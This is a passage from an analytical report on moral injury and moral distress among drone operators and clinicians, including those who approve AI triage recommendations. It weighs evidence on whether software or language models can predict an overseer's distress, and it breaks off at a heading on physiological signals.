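Nelson and colleagues offer several explanations. Remote experience may have less emotional impact, the Army may select resilient people, or operators may play down their symptoms to keep working. Yackley's account makes concealment plausible, because doctors treat most depression, anxiety and PTSD with a type of antidepressant that would have grounded him. Molenkamp, Weerdesteijn and Smeulers, in *A Playstation Mentality to Killing*, add that the belief that drone pilots are less prone to mental health problems could increase the stigma for those who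 have them.

PTSD records might also miss moral injury because clinicians couldn't record it as a diagnosis, and an operator who felt guilty but not afraid might never have met the criteria for PTSD. Xue and colleagues add that remote operators often don't meet the requirement of exposure to a traumatic event. This is less of an obstacle than it sounds because the current diagnostic manual accepts indirect exposure to disturbing details through professional work.

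Enemark has the opposite worry, that doctors will too readily diagnose PTSD in operators who regret killing and so overlook the underlying moral problem. If he is right, some morally injured operators appear in the Army's figures as PTSD cases.

None of this shows that the Army's operators were morally injured, because a gap in the records is compatible with many hidden cases or with none. Moral injury also tends to come with symptoms that PTSD questionnaires detect, so widespread moral injury should have left some trace.

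### Acting and witnessing among US veterans

That overlap was strong in a national survey, *The prevalence of moral distress and moral injury among U.S. veterans* (Litz, Walker and colleagues, 2025), which questioned a representative sample of 3,002 veterans in November 2023. Those with moral injury averaged 41.6 on a PTSD questionnaire that runs from 0 to 80, compared with 8.6 for those who had been through a potentially morally injurious event but had few symptoms. Widespread moral injury among the Army's operators would therefore probably have raised their PTSD scores too, unless they hid their symptoms. The Army data are evidence against moral injury on that scale, but they can't rule out a smaller group who suffered mainly from guilt.

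Almost 45% of the veterans reported a potentially morally injurious event, in or outside the military. The researchers classified 5.9% as having moral injury and another 4.1% as having moral distress, defined as a milder level of the same symptoms. These percentages depend heavily on the cutoff. A score counted as moral injury if it was at least 1.5 standard deviations above average, and in a bell-shaped distribution about 7% of scores are that high however well or badly people are doing. But the people above the cutoff reported much greater difficulty in their daily lives.

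The survey is more useful for comparing types of event. Among veterans with moral injury, 30.3% said their worst event was something they themselves had done or failed to do. Among those with few symptoms, only 10.3% said so. The odds ratio is:

(30.3 / 69.7) / (10.3 / 89.7) ≈ 3.8

The pattern was reversed for witnessing someone else's wrongdoing, which 26.9% of the morally injured and 50.2% of the others named as their worst event. Deployment to a war zone did not clearly distinguish the two groups. This fits the idea that people can be morally injured without being in physical danger, although the survey did not examine drone crews separately.

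This does not necessarily contradict the Air Force model, in which combat events had their greatest effect on witnessing. The Air Force researchers asked mainly what people had been through, while the veterans' survey measured how they were coping with it. Seeing terrible things may be common in drone work, but having caused one may be harder to live with.

An overseer who approves a recommendation could fall into either category. Litz, Walker and colleagues give the example of a service member who can't stop a suicide bombing because a weapon is faulty. That person might regard the event as a personal failure, as something others inflicted, or as both. The physician could likewise remember the patient's death as her own failure or as a failure of the software.

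### Does seeing the target up close cause the injury?

All of Campo's interviewees rejected the comparison between killing by drone and playing a video game, and 22 of them recalled stepping in to stop a strike that felt wrong. Some writers had feared that distance would make killing feel like a game. A rival hypothesis is that crews see their targets so closely through the camera that killing becomes harder to bear.

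Enemark suggests three possible causes of distress in drone operators: the camera's images can lead them to see the target as human again, they are in no physical danger themselves, and they move constantly between violence at work and peace at home. Drawing on Enemark's later work, Longo adds that people in danger usually feel some moral permission to kill, which remote operators lack. Operators may also see someone in great detail and have no direct way to help.

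In Radboud University's *Portret Tine Molendijk*, the researcher compares drone warfare with an average firefight in Afghanistan, where soldiers saw flames in the mountains but not exactly whom they were killing. A drone pilot wearing video goggles can follow a person until the two seem to be standing next to each other, and then sees the impact. Rauch and Ansari, who studied US Air Force drone personnel partly through their diaries, call this "distanciated intimacy". Yackley describes watching a man play with his children, hug his wife and feed his goats before walking to another compound to build a bomb.

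These accounts make the hypothesis plausible but do not test it. Enemark set out to highlight the risk of moral injury without measuring it, and Molendijk calls for research into how operators experience the technology.

Among the 74 crew members, neither high-definition video nor familiarity with the target was significantly linked to negative reactions. Campo likewise found no effect from high-definition video and no appreciable difference between crews who had tracked a target for a long time and those who had not. These findings suggest that visual intimacy is not the main cause, since clearer pictures and longer observation should then have made reactions worse.

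Other results fit the hypothesis poorly. Damage to objects raised the risk about as much as civilian casualties did, although crews don't become intimate with objects. The safety of friendly troops, whom the crews had never met, provoked the highest rates of emotional response in Campo's study. Yackley found the aftermath of a missile strike less traumatic than seeing what people on the ground did to one another.

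A weaker form of the hypothesis could still be true. With only 74 people, the interviews could easily have missed a modest effect. If the estimates for video quality and familiarity were about as imprecise as the one for civilian casualties, a risk increase below about 70% would not have been statistically significant. Every crew had some kind of video, so neither study could show what happens without it. The camera may be necessary for the distress because it lets crews see that a civilian has died, even if a sharper picture adds little.

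Braun (2026) takes a compatible view in *Moral injury in modern warfare*, arguing that technology and the other conditions of modern war alter how people experience responsibility rather than create moral injury from nothing. In another interview study, ten British Reaper operators described disturbing material on their screens as one source of moral injury, alongside poor psychological training and intense scrutiny of their work.

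Longo also summarises a 2026 chapter by Molendijk and two co-authors, which describes harms that do not depend on vivid images. A constant flow of information can give operators an illusion of control. If a sensor then fails or reports from the ground contradict each other, they may feel powerless just when they most need to act. Operators may also doubt that the criteria built into their systems are fair, and then lose trust in the organisation that told them to rely on those systems. A physician who relies on a triage ranking could be harmed in both ways.

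Blurring an image or shortening a clip may therefore spare crews some distress, but it will do less for someone troubled by knowing that civilians died.

### The study that Congress ordered

The US defence act for fiscal year 2026 directs the Secretary of Defense to study the mental health of drone operators, sensor operators and the intelligence staff who support them. According to the Special Operations Association of America, the study must assess how much they suffer from PTSD, moral injury, depression, burnout, anxiety and other conditions. The department had not yet done the study when the association described the order. If the study measures moral injury and PTSD separately in the same people, and includes people who have already left the job, it could resolve much of the conflict between the interviews and the Army records.

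## How does moral distress affect clinicians and their decisions to leave?

Researchers have surveyed far more clinicians than drone crews, and clinicians seem to be affected about as badly as soldiers. Maguen's *Prevalence of moral injury in nationally representative samples of combat veterans* found no difference between US healthcare workers and combat veterans in the rate of clinically meaningful moral injury. Both groups were about twice as likely to have it as first responders such as police officers and paramedics.

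If moral distress harms clinicians and drives them out of their jobs, a hospital has two reasons to want software that anticipates that distress. There is good evidence that distressed clinicians are worse off and think more about leaving, but much less evidence that distress causes them to leave.

### How common are distress and injury?

In a recent study in the *American Journal of Critical Care*, 55.6% of 304 intensive care nurses had moderate to severe symptoms of moral injury, according to *Moral Resilience, Work Environment Impact Moral Injury* (2026), a press release from AACN, the nursing association that publishes the journal. The nurses worked at 22 hospitals of one health system in the western United States and answered the survey in June and July 2023. Average scores fell below the threshold for clinically significant symptoms in only two groups, nurses with at least 21 years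 of experience and nurses who dealt with hospital chaplains almost every day. Experience may protect nurses, or those who could not cope may have left earlier.

Physicians report a good deal of distress too. Tutty, West and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Distress and Occupational Burnout in US Physicians*, asked 5,741 physicians to rate their work-related moral distress over the previous two weeks from 0 to 10. The average was 3.29, and 39.1% gave a rating of 4 or more, which the researchers class as high even though it is below the middle of the scale. Among people of working age, 41.6% of physicians had high distress, compared with 14.2% of other US workers. Only 7.5% to 12.2% of the physicians they contacted replied, depending on how they sent the survey, but a follow-up of people who had not replied found similar levels of burnout, which is some evidence that the sample was representative.

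Estimates of moral injury vary widely with the questionnaire. The meta-analysis *Prevalence of occupational moral injury and post-traumatic embitterment disorder* pooled studies that used a symptom scale designed for health professionals, and found clinically relevant signs in 45% (95% confidence interval 36% to 54%). *Moral injury is independently associated with suicidal ideation and suicide attempt* (Griffin, Maguen and colleagues, 2025) used the Moral Injury and Distress Scale and found probable moral injury in 7.3% of healthcare workers. Its sample was also broader, since about a quarter of the healthcare workers had retired and some had worked in support or administration. Bornemann-Cimenti and colleagues add that the scale for health professionals retains religious or spiritual elements, which may not suit secular staff. A hospital could cite whichever estimate supported its preference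 about buying distress-prediction software.

### Moral injury and suicide

Even the lower figure would matter if the people it describes were at risk of suicide or self-harm. Griffin's team surveyed 1,232 US combat veterans, healthcare workers and first responders in 2021 and found that 6.0% had probable moral injury. Of that group, 65.8% had thought about suicide or self-harm in the previous two weeks, compared with 8.8% of the other respondents, an odds ratio of about 20.

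Much of this reflects other conditions that often accompany moral injury. After Griffin and colleagues adjusted for probable PTSD, probable depression, occupation and demographic differences, the odds ratio fell to 3.38 (95% confidence interval 1.65 to 6.96). The association is still substantial, which suggests that a hospital screening its staff only for PTSD and depression would miss some of the risk.

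The result for suicide attempts is more striking but harder to interpret. Of those with probable moral injury, 40.5% had attempted suicide at some point in their lives, compared with 5.4% of the others. After adjustment, the odds ratio was 6.20 (2.87 to 13.40), and neither PTSD nor depression was significantly associated with attempts. But an attempt could have happened decades before the event that troubled the person. Someone who has attempted suicide may also be more prone to guilt and shame later, and the researchers accept that the influence could run in either direction. Only about 74 people across all three occupations had probable moral injury, so the study gives no separate estimate of the risk for clinicians.

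### Do distressed clinicians want to leave?

In the survey by Tutty and colleagues, 34.4% of physicians with high distress intended to leave their practice within two years, compared with 18.2% of those with low distress. Those with high distress were also more likely to plan to cut their clinical hours (33.9% compared with 23.6%).

These figures allow a rough estimate of what a hospital could gain. Overall, 24.5% of the physicians intended to leave. If those with high distress had been no keener to go than the rest, the figure would have been 18.2%, a reduction of:

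(24.5 − 18.2) / 24.5 ≈ 26%

Eliminating high moral distress might remove about a quarter of physicians' intentions to leave. The estimate is generous because no software will eliminate high distress, and because it assumes that distress causes the whole difference in intention to leave. The comparison doesn't adjust for burnout or working hours.

There seems to be no meta-analysis of moral distress and the intention to leave, but in individual surveys, nurses with more moral distress tend to be more inclined to leave. *Impact of Moral Distress, Person-Centred Care, and Nursing Professional Pride* found a correlation of 0.29 among 203 intensive care nurses in South Korea, and *Moral Distress and Turnover Intention Among Nurses in Saudi Arabia* found 0.33 among 160 nurses. *Impact of ethical climate, moral distress, and moral sensitivity on turnover intention* found 0.46 among 123 haemodialysis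 nurses. Squaring these correlations shows that moral distress and the intention to leave share between 8% and 21% of their variation, so most of the difference between nurses in their intention to leave is linked to other factors. In the South Korean survey, professional pride predicted the intention to leave slightly better than distress did.

*Measuring moral distress in Swedish maternal and neonatal healthcare* found that 32% of staff with high distress often or always intended to leave, compared with 14% of other staff. The gap is similar to the one among US physicians, although the countries, jobs and questionnaires differ.

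All these surveys measured distress and intentions at the same time, so people who had already decided to leave may have viewed their work more negatively. Maunder, Heeney and colleagues partly avoided this problem in *The relationship between moral distress, burnout, and considering leaving a hospital job* (2023) by following staff at a Toronto hospital during the pandemic. They measured moral distress in spring 2021 and asked about leaving about nine months later. Among patient-facing staff, 5% of those with minimal distress were considering leaving their job or healthcare altogether, compared with 35% of those with medium distress and 38% of those with high distress.

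Earlier distress predicted thoughts of leaving even after Maunder and colleagues adjusted for burnout, age and type of job. Their estimate implies that the odds were about 14 times as high in the high-distress group as in the minimal-distress group, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.3 to 150. The interval is so wide because only 22 patient-facing staff had minimal distress at the start, and only one of them (5%) was thinking of leaving. The odds did not differ significantly between the medium- and high-distress groups. The study supports the idea that distress comes before thoughts of leaving, but it can't show how much difference reducing distress would make.

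A much higher figure comes from a survey by Physicians for a National Health Program, a group that campaigns for a single public health insurer in the United States. Psychiatric Times' *A Moral Injury Update* (2025) reports preliminary results in which almost 70% of respondents had left or considered leaving their job, and about 25% were currently considering it because of moral distress. This is weaker evidence than the studies above. The group argues that profit-driven medicine causes moral injury, and clinicians who agree were probably more likely to respond. The article, by a psychiatrist who shares the group's aims, doesn't say how many people responded or how the group found them. The 70% also includes people who considered leaving but didn't.

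### From considering to leaving

Clinicians consider leaving a job because of moral distress more often than they leave one. Of the 45 cancer surgeons in *Prevalence and Risk Factors of Moral Distress Among Surgeons*, eight had considered leaving a previous job because of moral distress and three had left one.

*Adaptation and validation of the Brazilian version*, a larger survey of palliative care staff in Brazil, found 136 people who had considered leaving a post over moral distress but stayed, and 80 who had left, which is 37% of the two groups combined. On the same 432-point scale that hospitals use elsewhere, current distress averaged 127 among those who had left a post, 120 among those who had considered leaving but stayed, and 66 among those who had never considered it. Scores therefore differed widely between people who had thought about leaving and those who had not, but only slightly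 between those who left and those who stayed. The leavers' scores may have been higher in the job they left. Whether someone leaves may depend on savings, family and the chance of another job.

Both surveys relied on people's own explanations for leaving, sometimes given years later. They also missed anyone who had given up clinical work entirely, the most serious loss to a health system. To find out whether reducing distress keeps staff, a hospital would have to compare distress scores with later resignations.

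### Is burnout the real cause?

Moral distress and burnout often occur together, so effects that surveys link to one may come from the other. Among the US physicians, 75.1% of those with high distress had at least one symptom of burnout, compared with 30.7% of those with low distress. A quarter of the highly distressed physicians therefore had no symptoms of burnout, and many physicians were burned out for reasons that had little to do with morality.

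Kok, Van Gurp and colleagues, in *Complex interplay between moral distress and other risk factors of burnout*, tried to separate the causes by surveying 251 staff of Dutch intensive care units just before the pandemic. Their model describes emotional exhaustion, a main component of burnout, on a scale from 0 to 6. A male physician with average scores on everything else would be at 1.33, while staff with burnout averaged 2.23. An increase of one standard deviation in moral distress went with an increase of 0.18 in exhaustion. For distress alone to take him to the burnout average, it would have to be this many standard deviations above the mean:

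(2.23 − 1.33) / 0.18 = 5

Almost nobody is that distressed. Work that spills over into home life, for example when a nurse can't stop thinking about a patient at dinner, had twice the effect of moral distress (0.36). Some of that spillover may come from moral distress, which would add about 0.09 to the effect of distress, but it would still take other pressures as well to burn someone out. Kok and colleagues also found that the same level of distress was associated with less exhaustion among staff who felt supported by their direct supervisor.

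Burnout probably doesn't fully explain the wish to leave, however. The meta-analysis *Correlates of burnout among Chinese ICU nurses* reports a correlation of 0.32 between burnout and moral distress, based on only two studies, and 0.48 between burnout and the intention to leave. If moral distress made nurses want to leave only by burning them out, its correlation with that wish should be about 0.32 × 0.48, or 0.15. The surveys of nurses found correlations of at least 0.29. This comparison is rough because the numbers come from different countries and questionnaires, but it is consistent with the Toronto finding that distress predicted thoughts of leaving after adjustment for burnout.

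The Toronto study also found signs of a vicious circle. Staff who had become detached from their patients by autumn 2020 reported more moral distress the following spring, and staff who reported more distress were more exhausted and detached by early 2022. Because the researchers measured distress only once, they couldn't rule out that it was already present in autumn 2020. If the circle is real, a hospital could reduce moral distress by relieving overworked staff, without estimating anyone's distress.

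### What causes the distress?

The highest-scoring source of distress in Toronto was patient care that suffered from a lack of resources, equipment or beds. Caring for more patients than was safe and poor team communication came next, followed closely by families who insisted on aggressive treatment that staff thought was wrong for the patient. In South Korea, treatment that nurses saw as futile scored highest.

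The most distressing situations are not necessarily the ones that make people want to leave. Nurses may accept that some patients will die badly but resent an employer who makes it worse. Among the haemodialysis nurses, the intention to leave had a correlation of 0.53 with distress over how physicians practised, 0.42 with distress over institutional conditions, and only 0.27 with distress over futile care. The review *Correlates of turnover intention among nursing staff in the COVID-19 pandemic* includes a study of 79 Romanian intensive care nurses in which only distress about the system, as opposed to patients or colleagues, distinguished those who intended to leave. Nazarov, Forchuk and colleagues (2024) likewise found that betrayal and broken trust played a key part in Canadian healthcare workers' intentions to leave.

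Hierarchy and management also matter. In Toronto, 61% of nurses had high distress, compared with 47% of other health professionals. One explanation Maunder's team mention is that nurses must carry out treatment plans they had little part in making. But the Dutch survey found no significant difference between nurses and physicians. *Moral injury and mental health in healthcare workers* links the risk of moral injury among 2,004 workers in the US Veterans Affairs health system to short-staffing, weak support from managers and having little say in decisions. *The Role of Leadership in Supporting and Mitigating Moral Distress in Nursing* (Bolton, Willis and Byrne, 2025) reviews 20 studies and describes ward managers caught between the staff they speak for and the executives they report to.

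This evidence may understate the importance of single decisions, because the usual questionnaire gives so little weight to rare events. Some differences between specialties suggest that the decisions themselves contribute to distress. Compared with US physicians in the subspecialties of internal medicine, the odds of high distress were about three times as high for emergency physicians and less than half as high for pathologists, after adjustment for working hours and practice setting. Emergency physicians make urgent choices about patients in front of them, whereas pathologists mostly examine samples. But emergency departments are also crowded, which could explain some of the difference.

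Moral distress often involves both a single decision and a faulty system. Bornemann-Cimenti's team give the example of an anaesthesiologist who cancels an operation because the patient has a bad cough. The decision is medically defensible, but the patient goes back on the waiting list and the anaesthesiologist gets the blame. If the list were shorter, the same decision would be much less distressing. The physician who approved the triage ranking is in a similar position, because a second bed would have spared her the choice. If software gave her decision a distress score of 7, the score could be accurate without helping her, but a hundred such scores in a year might persuade the hospital to open another bed.

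The clinician's role in an event may also affect the form the harm takes. As Tutty's team summarise it, *Burnout and turnover risks for healthcare workers in the United States* (Usset, Baker and colleagues, 2024) found that witnessing a potentially morally injurious event was more likely to lead to turnover, while taking part in one was more likely to lead to burnout. An overseer who approves a harmful recommendation has taken part. If the pattern carries over to overseers, some of the worst affected will stay in their jobs, and a hospital that looks only at resignations will not notice them.

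It is still unclear how these causes combine in one person, as Hu and Li point out in *Moral distress risk profiling in ICU nurses*, which presents a machine-learning model of nurses' risk.

### Distress caused by AI tools

AI could add to the distress it is supposed to relieve. The main direct evidence is *Anticipatory moral distress in machine learning-based clinical decision support tool development* (2025), which studied clinicians helping to design a tool at one US medical institution. The tool was meant to identify medical and social risks to the health of obstetric outpatients. The researchers held three focus groups early in development and analysed how participants expected to relate to the tool. Some expectations were hopeful and others morally distressing.

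The distressing cases fell into three types. In a clinical conflict, the tool contradicts the clinician's assessment. The physician on the night shift would face this if she thought the second patient was sicker but the tool ranked the first higher. In a partial conflict, the tool captures only some of what matters. It might weigh the laboratory results correctly but leave out something the patient told her in confidence. In a resource conflict, a structural barrier to care makes the tool's advice hard to follow. A tool might correctly flag a pregnant woman as needing mental health support in a town where the wait for it would outlast her pregnancy.

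The last type is especially awkward for developers because a more accurate tool could make it worse. Before the hospital installed the tool, the clinician might not have known about the unmet need. Afterwards she knows what should happen but can't make it happen, which is almost exactly Jameton's definition of moral distress. Better predictions won't help her unless someone also funds the service.

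The participants had not yet used the tool, so their fears may not come true. Three focus groups at one institution also can't show how common such distress is. The large surveys don't report prevalence or leaving separately for clinicians who oversee AI, and most of their data are from 2019 to 2023, when far fewer clinicians worked with AI. They show that many clinicians are distressed by shortages, poor teamwork and treatment they think is wrong, but not whether approving an AI's recommendation makes it more distressing to decide who gets the last free bed.

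## How accurately can an overseer's distress be predicted?

Nearly all the research on predicting moral distress is about whether someone in given circumstances is likely to become distressed, rather than how they will feel about a particular decision. Hospital managers could use such predictions to plan rotas or decide whom to offer support. But software that shows a distress score beside a ranking of patients, or uses the score to change the ranking, would need to predict how a physician will feel if she gives the last bed to one patient instead of the other.

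### Predicting who is at risk

The most impressive figures come from Hu and Li, who surveyed 318 intensive care nurses at several large Chinese hospitals in the first half of 2025. By their measure, 28.6% of the nurses had high moral distress. They developed their model on 223 nurses and kept the other 95 for testing. After comparing 11 machine-learning methods, they chose a model that uses only six facts about a nurse. In order of importance, these are monthly night shifts, financial responsibility, psychological resilience, sleep quality, the ratio of nurses to patients, and weekly working hours.

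The model had an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.907. This is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen nurse with high distress a higher score than a randomly chosen nurse without. Guessing would achieve 0.5 and a perfect model 1. If the test group had the same share of distressed nurses as the whole sample, it contained about 27 of them and 68 others. The model would then have ranked about 1,665 of the 1,836 possible pairs of one nurse from each group correctly.

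The AUC only measures order, so a model could score well on it and still exaggerate everyone's risk. The Brier score checks the probabilities themselves:

Brier score = average of (predicted probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the nurse has high distress and 0 if not. An 80% prediction has a squared error of (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the nurse has high distress and 0.64 if not. The score is the average of these errors, so lower is better. Predicting the overall rate of 28.6% for every nurse would score 0.286 × 0.714, or about 0.204. Hu and Li's model scored 0.097, roughly half that.

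These results may not hold elsewhere. The test group included so few distressed nurses that the 95% confidence interval for the AUC runs from 0.834 to 0.980. If the researchers used the same 95 nurses to pick the best of 11 methods, the winner's score will also be somewhat inflated. They measured everything at one time, so the model may partly detect distress from its symptoms instead of predicting it, since a nurse may sleep badly because she is distressed. Hu and Li published the model in August 2026 as exploratory work that needs external validation before any clinical use, and nobody seems to have tested it on other nurses since.

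The six predictors cover working conditions and personal circumstances, and none describes a moral choice. The model would therefore give a nurse the same score whether she had spent the week on routine care or on treatment she thought was cruel. A similar model for physicians would give the physician the same score whichever patient got the bed.

Ethical experience can also help with prediction, as the link between harm to bystanders and distress in drone crews suggests. In *Moral Distress, Moral Resilience, and Organizational Factors in Predicting Consideration of Leaving*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) surveyed 268 nurses on infectious isolation wards in China, of whom 104 had considered leaving a post because of moral distress. They tested 20 predictors, including different kinds of moral distress, moral courage and the ethical climate of the hospital. The two that consistently stood out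 were distress over harm to patients' interests and difficulty coping with moral adversity. Night shifts, the top predictor in the other model, were not significantly linked to thoughts of leaving.

The AUCs were only 0.74 to 0.76, perhaps partly because the testing was stricter. Li and colleagues divided the nurses into five groups, tuned and trained each model on four of them and tested it on the fifth, then rotated the groups and repeated the process five times. Each nurse's score therefore came from models that had not been tuned or trained on that nurse's data. Thoughts of leaving may also be harder to predict than distress. But the task was easier than it looks, because the researchers used answers about moral distress to predict whether moral distress had made the same people think of leaving.

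Both models also rely on what nurses report about themselves. If a hospital used the answers to decide who could work in intensive care, nurses who wanted to stay there would have a reason to claim that they slept well.

### How many warnings would be wrong?

Even a fairly accurate model produces many false warnings when the condition is rare. Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 85%, so it flags 85% of the people who are truly at risk, and a specificity of 80%, so it correctly leaves alone 80% of those who are not. In a hospital with 1,000 staff, of whom 10% are at risk, it flags 85 of the 100 people at risk. It also flags 20% of the other 900, which is 180 people. The share of flagged staff who are truly at risk is:

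85 / (85 + 180) ≈ 32%

If 40% of staff are at risk, the same model flags 340 people correctly and 120 wrongly, so the share of flagged people who are at risk rises to 74%. The sensitivity and specificity are illustrative, but surveys provide realistic figures for the percentage of staff at risk.

| What the model looks for | Share of staff affected | Correct flags per 1,000 | False flags per 1,000 | Flags that are correct |
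|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probable moral injury, in a broad sample | 6% | 51 | 188 | 21% |
| Probable moral injury, after a potentially morally injurious event | 10% | 85 | 180 | 32% |
| High moral distress, among Hu and Li's nurses | 28.6% | 243 | 143 | 63% |
| High moral distress, among US physicians | about 40% | 340 | 120 | 74% |

The 6% is the overall rate Griffin and colleagues found. The 10% comes from *The role of measurement in moral injury care*, in which about 66 of the 645 people who had been through such an event screened positive. That count includes everyone with severe symptoms and a quarter of those with moderate ones.

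A hospital could therefore use such a model to find common distress, but most of its warnings about lasting injury would be wrong. A false warning would do little harm if it only led to the offer of a chat, but it could damage a staff member's career if it led to their removal from intensive care. The model would also miss 15% of the people at risk, so managers could not assume that someone without a warning was coping.

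The problem is much worse for single decisions. Suppose that one approval in 1,000 leaves a physician with lasting distress, and that software could detect such approvals with the same sensitivity and specificity. Over 1,000 approvals, it would raise about 200 false alarms and have an 85% chance of flagging the distressing one, but the physician would probably have stopped reading the warnings by then.

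### How well do people predict their own regret?

There seems to be no published test of software that predicts an overseer's guilt about a specific decision. The nearest substitute is research on affective forecasting, which means predicting one's own or another person's future feelings. This research mostly covers people's forecasts about themselves. Those forecasts are a useful benchmark because overseers know things about themselves that the software does not.

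People often expect to feel more regret than they do. In *Looking forward to looking backward*, Gilbert, Morewedge and colleagues (2004) asked subway riders to imagine missing a train either narrowly or by a wide margin. The riders expected much more regret and self-blame after a near miss. But among people who had actually missed a train, those who had nearly caught it felt no more regret than those who had missed it by a wide margin. The researchers attribute this to people being better at avoiding self-blame than they realise, so those who pay to avoid regret may be buying "emotional insurance that they do not actually need". If overseers make the same mistake, software that relied on their forecasts could sacrifice some benefit to patients to prevent guilt that the overseers would never have felt.

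But people can also underestimate their regret. Students in another of Gilbert's studies had overestimated how much regret they would feel after narrowly losing a contest, but Fernandez-Duque and Landers (2008), in *Feeling more regret than I would have imagined*, pointed out that the losers had received a consolation prize, which may have helped them see the loss as a small win. Fernandez-Duque and Landers ran a similar contest without one. Students arranged household products by price in two ways and chose which arrangement to submit for a chance to win $10. Some then learned that the arrangement they had rejected was correct, while others only imagined this. When they marked their regret on a 225-millimetre line, the real losers averaged 146 and those who imagined losing averaged 104. The real losers were also more cautious in a card game straight afterwards, where 78% declined to risk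 their winnings on one more card, compared with 33% of those who had imagined losing.

The result is less secure than it looks. Of the 30 people who actually lost, Fernandez-Duque and Landers excluded 12 because they suspected a trick, and those 12 averaged only 95. Including them would lower the overall average to about 125, which is still higher than the forecasts, but the gap would be half as large.

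Together, the two contests suggest that regret depends on whether people can find a consoling way to describe what happened. If the physician can console herself that there was only one bed, she may recover sooner than she expects. But if she came close to overriding the ranking before she approved it, she knows which choice would have saved the second patient. Her regret may then be worse than she expects, even though a case file would show the same approval in both cases.

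Software also cannot correct forecasts by subtracting a standard amount from each one. In *Biased Forecasting of Postdecisional Affect*, people who made a reasonable offer in a negotiation and unexpectedly failed felt less regret than they had predicted, but students who got better marks than they expected felt marginally more regret than they had predicted.

People predict their feelings about ordinary events more accurately. In one of the two studies in *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life* (Moeck, Grewal and colleagues, 2026), 69 people named the event they were least looking forward to each morning for two weeks. They predicted how it would make them feel, then rated their actual feelings that evening. On a scale from 1 to 5, their negative feelings averaged 1.86 in the predictions and 1.71 in the evening ratings. They also predicted fairly well which events would be worse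 than usual. However, the events were mild, and the questionnaire asked about shame and embarrassment but not guilt.

Errors were larger for predictions further ahead. In the other study, 209 adults in Australia predicted their mood and then rated it several times a day. On a scale from 0 to 100, they overestimated their negative feelings by about 6 points for the next day and 16 points for the coming week. The errors were smaller when measured against participants' retrospective ratings of the whole day or week, but the weekly forecast was still 8 points too high. Moral injury can last for years, and nobody has shown that people can forecast their feelings that far ahead.

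To break a tie between two equally good treatments, an AI system only needs to predict which one will distress the overseer more. The earlier formula, which subtracts the overseer's distress from the patient's benefit, also requires an estimate of how much more, because an error in that estimate can reverse the ranking.

### From imagined dilemmas to real decisions

A developer training software to predict distress would have little data from real decisions, since hospitals don't usually record how guilty physicians feel about each one. It would be much easier to ask physicians how guilty they would feel in vignettes, which are short written dilemmas. But experiments on cheating suggest that their answers could be misleading.

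Teper, Inzlicht and Page-Gould (2011), in *Are We More Moral Than We Think?*, gave students 15 tedious sums and offered $5 for getting at least 10 right. The researchers told them that a software glitch would reveal the answer if they pressed the space bar, and that nobody would know if they did. On average, these students cheated on about one problem. Another group, who saw the same problems but only predicted what they would do, expected to cheat on about five.

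The researchers think real temptation stirs up emotions that imagining it does not. In later experiments that support this, Teper, Tullett and colleagues (2015, *Errors in Moral Forecasting*) gave some forecasters false readings suggesting that their bodies were highly aroused, and these forecasters' predictions moved closer to how people really behaved. A physician who fills in vignettes over lunch would also lack the emotions of a real decision, so software trained on her answers would learn how she feels when she imagines such decisions rather than when she makes them.

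Cheating on sums for $5 is very different from rationing intensive care, and these experiments tested predictions of behaviour, not of guilt. The direction of the error also varies. In *Are We More—or Less—Moral Than We Think?*, Teper told the Association for Psychological Science that other researchers had found people acting less morally than they forecast.

Studies of sacrificial dilemmas, in which people say whether they would harm one person to save several, face a similar difficulty. According to *Beyond Trolleyology*, the evidence that these answers predict real moral behaviour is "rather mixed". Part of the problem is that many of the studies compared one answer with one act. A single observation of either is unreliable, so the true connection could be stronger than the studies suggest. A developer could reduce this problem by asking each physician about many cases.

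More vignettes would not help with uncertainty about outcomes, which affects a triage decision as much as a drone strike. Suppose the second patient had a 30% chance of dying, and that the physician's distress would be 9 out of 10 if it happened and 2 if it did not. Her expected distress is:

0.3 × 9 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.1

The average of 4.1 is correct, but she will never feel that level of distress. She will feel either much worse than that or nearly fine, depending almost entirely on whether the patient lives. Software that displays only the average hides this dependence, which is what she would most need to know about her own risk.

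### Can language models do better?

A language model can read a description of a decision and take its moral details into account, unlike a model built on data about night shifts and sleep. In recent tests, the better language models were about as good as a stranger at some parts of predicting distress.

*CAREBench* (Sun, Gross and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,000 accounts of emotional events from people who also reported what they had felt and why. For half of these accounts, five strangers each read the story and guessed the writer's feelings. Six language models did the same task. The stronger models matched or beat the strangers on some measures, but they were worse at reconstructing the writer's reasoning, such as how much control the writer felt and whom the writer held responsible. This is a serious weakness for predicting guilt, which depends on those judgments. The models also failed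 to reproduce the differences between people who read the same story.

The strangers chose most emotions less often than the writers did, but guilt was one of the few that appeared relatively more often in their answers. A model trained on strangers' answers might therefore attribute guilt to a physician who does not feel it.

Earlier models did worse. *Fluent but Unfeeling* (2025) compared the answers of models such as GPT-4o with the emotions that people had disclosed about themselves. Without examples to learn from, no model was right more than 40% of the time. Newer models than those in both tests may do better, but they can improve only so much when the text leaves out what determines the feeling. For example, a model cannot tell from a case file that the second patient reminded the physician of her father.

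Feelings seem easier to predict when people are talking about something that matters to them. El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026), in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, tested models on recordings of speech and measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is none. In unscripted monologues, the models' agreement with speakers' own ratings was about 0.3 for how positive or negative they felt and close to zero for how calm or excited they felt. When the content mattered most to the speakers, agreement on positive and negative feelings reached 0.8.

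This result is encouraging because deciding who gets the last bed matters to the physician. But the language model that made the best predictions had also judged which monologues were personally significant, and the researchers checked only a tenth of its judgments by hand. The model also had the speaker's words, whereas triage software would have to produce its score before the physician had said anything. A scale from positive to negative also can't distinguish guilt about the patient from anger at the managers who closed the other beds.

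Forecasting a feeling is harder than recognising one. *UKP_Psycontrol at SemEval-2026 Task 2* (2026), an entry in a language-processing competition, used people's writing over time to rate their current mood and predict how it would change. Language models rated current mood well, especially when they had background on the writer. Recent changes in a person's mood were the most useful information for predicting later ones, and the text added little. If the same is true of overseers, the software would need a running record of the physician's mood, which she might not want her employer to have.

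In a proper test, researchers would record the software's estimate before each decision, along with the overseer's own forecast, and ask her about her distress the next day and again months later. If the physician can predict her distress as well as the software can, the hospital could ask her instead of using the software.

### What physiological signals can show

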